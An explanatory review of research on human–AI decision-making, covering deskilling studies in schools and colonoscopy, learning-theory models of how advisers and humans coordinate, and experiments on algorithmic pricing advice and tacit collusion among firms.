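If the doctor uses only the first test, she keeps adding a guess about the second, which is irrelevant. Using only the second test teaches her that it is irrelevant, but leaves her guessing the result of the first, which matters. Using the second test once and the first from then on permanently corrects her belief, and the advantage over using the same test every time grows with each further patient.

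Guan and colleagues prove that the best policy varies the tests for a time and then uses a fixed set. In their simulations with two tests, the best fixed selection achieved 93% of the best possible performance when the correlation was 0.5, but only 53% when it was 0.99. Finding the best policy is again NP-hard, though approximations worked well in small simulations.

These results depend on how the doctor learns. In the model, she revises a test's weight only after seeing its result. A real doctor whose estimates were always too high might begin to doubt her beliefs about the other tests too. She might also fail to learn from a single patient, especially if the outcome became known months later. Neither study tested its model on people.

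### Do people lose skill or gain it?

Several experiments have measured how well people perform after they lose the machine's help. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people practise fraction arithmetic, some with GPT-5 and some without. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set everyone three more problems. In the better controlled of two such experiments, with 585 people in the analysis, those who had used the AI solved 71% of these problems and the others solved 77%.

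The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. The groups had done about equally well on a test at the start. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested in learning.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 124 people solving logic puzzles. People could give up part of their score to have an AI reveal the position of one object. Those who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests made no clear difference. The researchers also randomly varied the size of the score deduction for help. People improved least when the deduction was small, but the evidence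 for this is weak.

Schools provide stronger evidence, from a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better in mathematics practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) reports that a version that acted as a tutor, with guidance from teachers, largely removed the harm.

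All these people were still learning, and most took the final test soon after practising. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such results don't establish a lasting loss of skill, and cites another experiment, by Karny and colleagues, that found no later loss or gain.

The best evidence on professionals comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study of examinations that doctors performed without AI. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these examinations before their clinics introduced the software and in 22.4% afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

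In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using such software. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
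| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After allowing for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant lasting change in either group. The study included too few doctors to rule out a gain or loss of several percentage points.

A finding of no change can also hide a loss. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came about 17 months after their first, and they might have improved in that time without the software. Heydari notes more generally that testing people after they have used AI doesn't show what they would have learned without it. Showing that requires a comparison group that never had AI.

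Some evidence suggests that training with a machine can improve people's skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with detection software later performed better colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it, but they studied only six doctors. However, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites research by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool came to defer to it and stopped improving.

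The difference may depend on where people start. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models people who delegate more when the AI does better than they do, and who lose practice when they delegate. In the model, those who start with enough skill and little reliance keep learning, while others delegate more and more and lose their skill. With a better AI, more people lose their skill, even though the AI's help looks beneficial for longer. The model is deliberately simple and isn't fitted to data on real people.

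A doctor who has lost a skill can't catch the machine's mistakes or handle the cases it defers, though the loss may not matter if the machine is always available and reliable. The usual measure of success, how much better people perform with AI than without it, can also hide the loss. In an example from Heydari, people's performance with AI falls from 90 to 85, while their performance without it falls from 80 to 70. The apparent benefit of the AI grows from 10 points to 15, even though decisions have become worse. To notice this, a hospital has to keep testing its doctors without the software.

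## What does each approach assume about coordination?

If a person is adapting to a machine while a designer fits the machine to the person's habits, those habits will change. In a minimal example, a machine detects whether a switch is up or down, and a human has to guess which. The machine sends a 0 or a 1. It can report straight, sending 1 when the switch is up, or reversed, sending 0 when the switch is up. The human can also read the message straight or reversed. The table shows how often the human guesses correctly.

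| | Human reads straight | Human reads reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine reports straight | 100% | 0% |
| Machine reports reversed | 0% | 100% |

Neither way of reporting is better in itself, and the same is true of the two ways of reading. If a designer tested the machine on a group in which half the people read its reports straight and half reversed them, both ways of reporting would score 50%.

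Learning from mistakes doesn't guarantee that the machine and the human will use the same convention. Suppose the machine reports straight, the human reads reversed, and both switch after a mistake. The machine now reports reversed and the human reads straight, so they are wrong again. They will never be right if both switch after every mistake, but if only one switches, they will be right from the second round on.

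### A model with two learners

With two policies on each side, a single mistake is enough to sort things out, provided that one side holds still. Real advisers have many more possible policies, and the people they advise have private information. Bordt and von Luxburg model this as a series of T rounds, such as a doctor reading alerts about one patient after another. Each round has three steps:

1. The machine sees its information x about the case and sends a message r.
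2. The human sees r and some private information z, and chooses one of K actions.
3. Both sides see the action and receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

The machine has N₁ policies, each of which turns x into a message r, which can be any kind of advice. The human has N₂ policies, each of which turns r and z into an action. Regret is the total reward lost over all rounds, compared with the pair of policies that works best together. The researchers ask how low the two sides can keep their regret on the hardest problem of a given size.

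Besides private information, the model includes *opacity*, meaning that neither side knows the other's set of policies. The machine can't work out what the human would have done after a different message, and the human doesn't know which other messages the machine might have sent. Because the two share a reward, any difficulty lies in coordination, not cooperation.

Without private information and opacity, the two could learn like a single decision maker, with regret of at most √(2TK ln(N₁N₂)). Because of the logarithm, extra policies make learning only slightly harder. If a single decision maker has 10,000 policies and two possible actions, each result is informative about many policies, because an action that turns out well counts in favour of every policy that would have chosen it.

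### Why advising can be hard even if the human never changes

Either private information or opacity can remove this advantage. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that worst-case regret is at least c√(TN₁) for some positive constant c, even with only two actions and a human who follows one fixed policy.

For example, software might have 10,000 ways of displaying a scan. The doctor treats the patient correctly after some displays and not after others, for reasons the software has no data on. When the software tries one display, it can learn whether the doctor then chose the right treatment, but not what the doctor would have done after the other 9,999. It therefore has to try each display to find out how often it leads to the right treatment. This is true even if the doctor has only two treatments to choose from, because the software doesn't know which display leads to which treatment.

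The human in the proof fails to learn that one action is always right, which anyone free to experiment would soon discover without advice. The researchers also sketch a version in which the right action varies at random and the human may choose freely. They are convinced the result still holds, but they don't give a full proof.

The result also concerns the worst case, in which the doctor's reaction to one display can't be used to predict the reaction to any other. Real doctors probably react in similar ways to similar displays. Bordt and von Luxburg conclude that a designer needs good ideas in advance about what kind of advice will work. A response model can provide these ideas, but only if it stays accurate when the advice changes.

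### Letting the human choose the machine's policy

A simple strategy in which the human tells the machine which policy to use comes close to the lower bound. The human gives a weight to every pair of policies. In each round, the human draws a machine policy at random according to these weights, and the machine uses it to produce a message. The human then draws an action, again according to the weights, and adjusts the weights after seeing the reward.

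This lets the human compare many ways of reading the machine at once. Having seen the message, the human can work out which action each of their own policies would have chosen. But the round reveals nothing about the machine's other policies, because the human never sees the messages they would have produced. Regret is therefore at most

√(2TKN₁ ln(N₁N₂)).

The number of human policies appears only inside the logarithm, while the number of machine policies also appears outside it. In the switch example, the human would tell the machine to report straight and then try both ways of reading its reports, making at most one mistake.

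The guarantee is useful only if the machine has few policies. With 100,000 rounds, two actions and 10,000 machine policies, the bound is above 190,000, but the most anyone can lose is 100,000. With ten machine policies and ten human ones, the bound is about 4,300. The researchers also acknowledge that no real person could do the calculations.

Hospitals can do something similar without the calculations by developing a few candidate systems from past records and testing which one doctors work with best. Bordt and von Luxburg argue that, without further assumptions about the problem, this common practice is close to the best possible. It also limits experimentation to a controlled study, which matters because trying out bad advice on patients is hard to justify.

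### When the two sides can learn separately

Learning is easier under a condition called *policy space independence*. Let Y(f, g) be the average reward when the machine uses policy f and the human uses policy g. The condition is that, for any two machine policies and any two human policies,

Y(f₁, g₁) − Y(f₂, g₁) = Y(f₁, g₂) − Y(f₂, g₂).

This condition means that the gain from replacing one machine policy with another is the same however the human reads the messages. The switch example violates it as strongly as possible. Changing from reversed to straight reporting raises accuracy by 100 percentage points if the human reads the messages straight, and lowers it by 100 points if the human reads them as reversed.

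A fixed division of labour satisfies the condition. Suppose the machine decides 60% of cases and the human decides the rest without advice. If a new machine policy raises accuracy in the machine's cases from 80% to 90%, the team's accuracy rises by six percentage points, however well the human decides the rest. Each can therefore improve independently, as long as the division doesn't change while they learn.

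Learning to defer changes the division as it learns, but it satisfies the condition because it assumes the human's policy is fixed. This makes g₁ and g₂ the same, so the two sides of the equation are always equal.

Advising the doctor with 10,000 displays was hard even though that doctor was also fixed. Deferral is easier because it needs only K + 1 messages: one for each of the K actions and one for "defer". If there are two actions, each of the machine's 10,000 policies sends one of three messages in any case, so the result of sending a message is informative about every policy that would have sent it. With 10,000 displays, each policy may send a different message, and the result is then informative about only one policy.

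If policy space independence holds and there are M possible messages, both sides can learn separately with regret of at most √(8T max{K, M} ln(max{N₁, N₂})). For deferral, the bound is √(8T(K + 1) ln N₁). The table gives the figures for 100,000 rounds, 10,000 machine policies and two actions.

| Problem | Bound on regret | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a fixed human, any number of messages | at least c√(TN₁) | about 31,600 × c |
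| Learning to defer | at most √(8T(K + 1) ln N₁) | about 4,700 |

The proof doesn't specify c. If c is less than about 0.15, the first value is smaller than the second, so the table doesn't show that unrestricted advice is seven times as hard at this size. Comparing how the bounds grow is more informative. When the number of machine policies rises from 100 to 10,000, the lower bound for unrestricted advice grows by a factor of 10, while the upper bound for deferral grows by a factor of only 1.4.

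A small set of messages may not be enough if the human is learning too. Bordt and von Luxburg consider a machine that can send only "yes" or "no" to a human who is learning when to overrule it. They conjecture that if both sides have N₁ policies, worst-case regret is at least of order √(TN₁ ln N₁). A new manager who receives hiring recommendations is in this situation, so advice may be hard to learn to use even when it looks simple.

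Low regret also doesn't guarantee good decisions, because regret is measured only against the best pair of policies available to the team. Suppose a drug helps patients who have exactly one of two genetic variants and harms everyone else. Each variant occurs in half of all patients, independently of the other. The machine can detect one variant and the doctor the other. Each alone can do no better than guess, and neither can any deferral system in which the doctor decides as if working alone. If the machine reported what it detected and the doctor understood the report, every decision would be right. Deferral is easier to learn partly because it excludes this kind of communication.

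### What each approach holds still

The other approaches also make coordination manageable by treating something as fixed or known.

| Approach | What is fixed | Who learns | Who knows whose rule | What the machine may say | What breaks if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The human's habits | The machine, from past decisions | The machine has a model of the human | Anything the model covers | Forecasts fail when advice changes the habits |
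| Recommendation | The human's response to a given rule | The designer, from data or trials | The designer assumes or tests how the human responds | An action or a blank | The human reads a recommendation or a blank in an unintended way |
| Disclosure to naive readers | The reader's beliefs about how facts go together | Nobody | The designer knows how the reader thinks, and the reader ignores the machine's rule | A few facts | Readers see a meaning in the choice of facts that isn't there |
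| Disclosure to sophisticated readers | The machine's announced rule | Nobody | Each side knows the other's | A few facts, whose selection also carries information | Readers who don't know the rule miss part of the message |
| Deferral | The human's accuracy on each kind of case | The machine | The machine has an estimate of the human's accuracy | An answer that takes effect, or "defer" | Accuracy changes with the cases the human receives |
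| Delegation | The machine after its release | The human, from experience | The human knows where the machine does well | Nothing before the human hands over a case | After an update, the human hands over the wrong cases |
| Independent combination | Both judges and the rule that combines them | Nobody, or the designer who fits the rule | Neither judge needs to know the other's | Nothing until both have answered | The two judges come to make the same mistakes |

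McLaughlin and Spiess's recommendation framework assumes less about coordination than most approaches, because it lets the manager's response depend on how the firm explains the machine's rule and on the manager's experience with it. But it does assume monotonicity, meaning that a "hire" recommendation never makes a manager less likely to hire, which rules out a manager who reads "hire" as "don't hire".

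This is reasonable because the word "hire" already has a shared meaning. That meaning covers the direction of the advice, but not its strength or what a blank means. A manager and a machine can therefore use "hire" in the same sense and still fail to coordinate on how often the manager should follow it.

Disclosure has the same problem, but more severely, because a fact such as a gap in employment doesn't imply a particular decision by itself. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* recommends designing for naive readers, which avoids the need to agree on what the selection of facts means.

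### Does a fixed human solve the problem?

Assuming that the human's behavior is fixed solves the coordination problem if the human would behave the same way whatever rule the machine used. Independent combination comes closest to ensuring this, because the human answers before seeing anything from the machine. In most other cases, the assumption leaves the problem unsolved.

People may misread a deferral even though it seems to contain no advice. Some clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment may have taken a deferral as a hint that nothing was wrong. If so, they drew information from a deferral that the system's designers had assumed conveyed none.

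Experience can also change how people respond to recommendations. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes between decisions that match a recommendation whether or not the person sees it and decisions that match only if the person sees it. A decision can move from one group to the other with experience. For example, a doctor may learn from past alerts to order the recommended test without one.

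Short trials would miss such changes. The same study determined or estimated the number of decision makers and the number of decisions each made for 244 trials, and found that trials with more decision makers tended to record fewer decisions from each. A trial in which many people each decide a few cases gives a good estimate of how beginners respond to a machine, but a hospital needs to know how its doctors will respond after a year.

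A designer can allow for adaptation by measuring people's responses, improving the machine, and then measuring again, as Hilgard and colleagues did. Holding one side still while the other changes avoids the endless mismatch in the switch example, but the team may settle on the worse of two codes. Suppose a team is always right when both sides use the straight code, but right only 80% of the time when both use the reversed code, because the machine makes errors when it reports in reverse. If a team using the reversed code changes only one side, its accuracy falls to 20% or less. That drop discourages changing either side alone, and the team can reach the better code only if both sides change together.

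Whole industries can get stuck with a worse design in the same way. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out that early designs often become the norm even when better ones exist, and that market forces won't necessarily correct this.

Learning on both sides at once is harder to analyse. *Decentralized Online Bandit Optimization on Directed Graphs with Regret Bounds* (2023) extends learning from a shared reward to hierarchies of several players, which could describe software that advises a nurse who then advises a doctor. Its regret bounds depend on assumptions about the rewards. The paper also cites a result by Goktas and colleagues on games in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. A leader who learns will reach the equilibrium if the follower always makes the best response, but this is not guaranteed if the follower is also learning.

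Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, study a designer who can't commit to a rule in advance and a reader who learns from experience how to respond to each message. If the reader learns well, the designer can still do almost as well as with a reader who knew the rule from the start. The shortfall is at most of the order of the square root of the reader's average regret per round.

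That can take a long time. If the reader's total regret grows like √T, the shortfall shrinks like 1/T^(1/4), so reducing it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. These results cover readers without private information, but private information is much of the reason for involving a human. Lin and Chen also show that a designer can sometimes do significantly better against certain simple learners than against a reader who responds perfectly. So a reader who learns from experience may be open to exploitation when the designer and reader want different things.

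### Training, explanation and stable conventions

A firm can avoid some of this learning by telling people how the machine works. In the switch example, telling them "1 means up" solves the problem completely. For a hiring algorithm, the firm could explain what a blank means, how often the machine recommends hiring, and which facts it uses. An explanation of a single prediction may not convey this, since a manager could understand why the machine rated one applicant highly without knowing that it never gives advice on engineers.

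But explanation has limits. Many people in McLaughlin and Spiess's experiment misunderstood a rule they could read on the screen, so a rule that people can remember may work better than a more refined one that they can't.

Practice can teach what an explanation leaves out, such as how far to trust the machine in different kinds of cases. It works best if the machine stays the same. Bordt and von Luxburg's bounds illustrate the difference. Suppose a doctor has ten ways (N₂ = 10) of reading a machine that outputs only "yes" or "no", and there are two possible actions. If the machine never changes, an ideal learner's regret over 1,000 cases (T = 1,000) is at most √(4T ln N₂), or about 96. If the machine also has ten policies and the doctor must find the best of those too, the bound rises to about 429. Real doctors aren't ideal learners, so neither figure predicts how long training would take.

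Practice also requires feedback. In the model, both sides see the reward after every decision. In court, because of the selective labels problem, a judge may learn little in a year about when to overrule a risk score. Training on past cases with known outcomes could help, but most of those cases involve defendants whom earlier judges released.

When a convention is stable, new users can learn it from others. Bordt and von Luxburg think "the human" in their model can stand for a whole profession, whose members learn from one another how to read a system. This works only if the system's outputs mean the same thing in every hospital and still do after an update. If an update has to change the meaning, the company should tell everyone at once, as a country would have to if it changed which side of the road people drive on.

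Even a good convention can fail if some people also consult their own AI, as clients do in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*. The same recommendation then leads to different decisions, even though every client understands it the same way.

Designers can also reduce the number of points at which the person or the AI has to interpret the other. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe a model by Demirer and colleagues in which a job consists of steps in a fixed order. If an AI does three steps in a row, a person has to check only the final result, but if steps that only a person can do lie between them, the work changes hands several times. Two jobs with the same number of steps suitable for AI may therefore benefit from it to very different degrees. Longer runs of AI steps save effort but give the person fewer chances to notice a mistake early.

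### When several people receive advice

A person can understand a machine perfectly and still do badly because other people are following it too. An app can save one driver time by sending them down a quiet road, but sending a thousand drivers there makes the road busy. People who receive advice therefore have to coordinate with one another as well as with the machine.

Successful coordination among competing firms may harm everyone else. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The department alleged that the software used data from competing landlords and enabled them to raise rents together.

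Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025), in *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, tested how advice affects competition between firms. They put 129 people into groups of three. Each person played a firm and chose how many units to produce, from 0 to 100, in each of 25 rounds. The price was 100 minus the group's total output, or zero if the total exceeded 100, and each unit cost 1 to produce.

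If each of the three firms produces 24.75 units, none can gain by changing its output alone, and each earns about 613. This is the game's *Nash equilibrium*. If each cuts its output to 16.5 units, the price rises and each earns about 817. But any one of them could then produce 33 units and earn 1,089, so keeping output low requires cooperation.

Some groups received no advice. In others, an algorithm calculated the most profitable output for each firm, assuming that its two competitors would repeat their previous choices, and added a little random variation. One version gave each participant their own recommendation. Another gave all three participants the average of their recommendations. A third gave individual recommendations but lowered each by 8.25 units without telling participants.

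The table shows output and profit per person in the last round, calculated from the researchers' fitted model.

| Advice | Output | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 435 |
| Shared, unbiased | 27.5 | 448 |
| Individual, unbiased | 24.9 | 591 |
| Individual, biased towards low output | 21.5 | 700 |

People with biased advice produced significantly less than every other group. They earned significantly more than people with no advice or shared advice, but their lead over people with unbiased individual advice could be due to chance. They could not talk to one another, and nobody had asked them to keep output low. Their extra earnings would have come from consumers paying higher prices.

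The biased algorithm couldn't have held output at 16.5 units, because it still calculated the most profitable response to the competitors. If both competitors produced 16.5, it would recommend 24.75. All three firms could follow the advice and keep receiving the same advice, apart from the random variation, only if each produced about 20.6 units. Participants produced close to this amount by the end, although their choices did not move steadily closer to the advice.

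Shared advice was less effective than individual advice, partly because it often suited nobody exactly. Suppose three firms produce 20, 25 and 30 units. Their individual recommendations would be 22, 24.5 and 27, so the shared recommendation of 24.5 would be right only for the second firm. Yet the researchers calculated that people would have earned more if everyone had followed the shared advice perfectly than if everyone had followed the individual advice perfectly. They missed this gain because they didn't follow the shared advice closely enough.

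Rebholz and colleagues can't say why people preferred individual advice. They told participants whether the advice was individual or shared, and the word "individual" may have suggested higher quality. They also didn't test shared advice with a bias towards low output, so the experiment doesn't show that collusion requires individual advice.

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, found nearly the opposite when people could choose whether to use an algorithm. Their 300 participants acted as firms in two-firm markets, where 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper firm and would pay at most 4. If both firms charged 4, each earned 120 per round. A firm that charged 3 while the other charged 4 took every customer and earned 180.

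The algorithm had learned, by playing against other algorithms, to keep prices high. It charged 4 as long as both firms did. If the other firm undercut it, it charged 1 in the next round and returned to 4 once both firms had charged 1. Undercutting therefore earned 210 over two rounds (180, then 30), compared with 240 for two rounds at 4. Two copies of the algorithm would have charged 4 indefinitely.

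One group of participants could let the algorithm set all their prices for a whole game. A second group could receive the algorithm's prices as recommendations and override them. A third group had no algorithm. Each participant played five games, and after every round the game had a 95% chance of continuing.

More people used the algorithm when they could override it, which fits Dietvorst and colleagues' research on algorithm aversion. But use declined over time whether or not people could override it. In the first game, prices were highest among people who could delegate fully. By the last game, prices were significantly lower in both groups with access to the algorithm than in the group without it.

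People repeatedly overrode the recommended prices or undercut competitors who used the algorithm, which discouraged others from using it. The advice benefited the firms only if both followed it, and participants couldn't count on that. The type of competition may also help explain why biased advice worked in the experiment by Rebholz and colleagues but not here. A firm that produces a little more than its competitors lowers the price for everyone, while a firm that charges slightly less takes the whole market.

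These effects would not have appeared in a test with a single user or in a simulation where everyone obeys the algorithm. To find out how advice will affect a market, researchers have to give it to several people who can ignore it and react to one another, and measure the effects on customers as well as firms.
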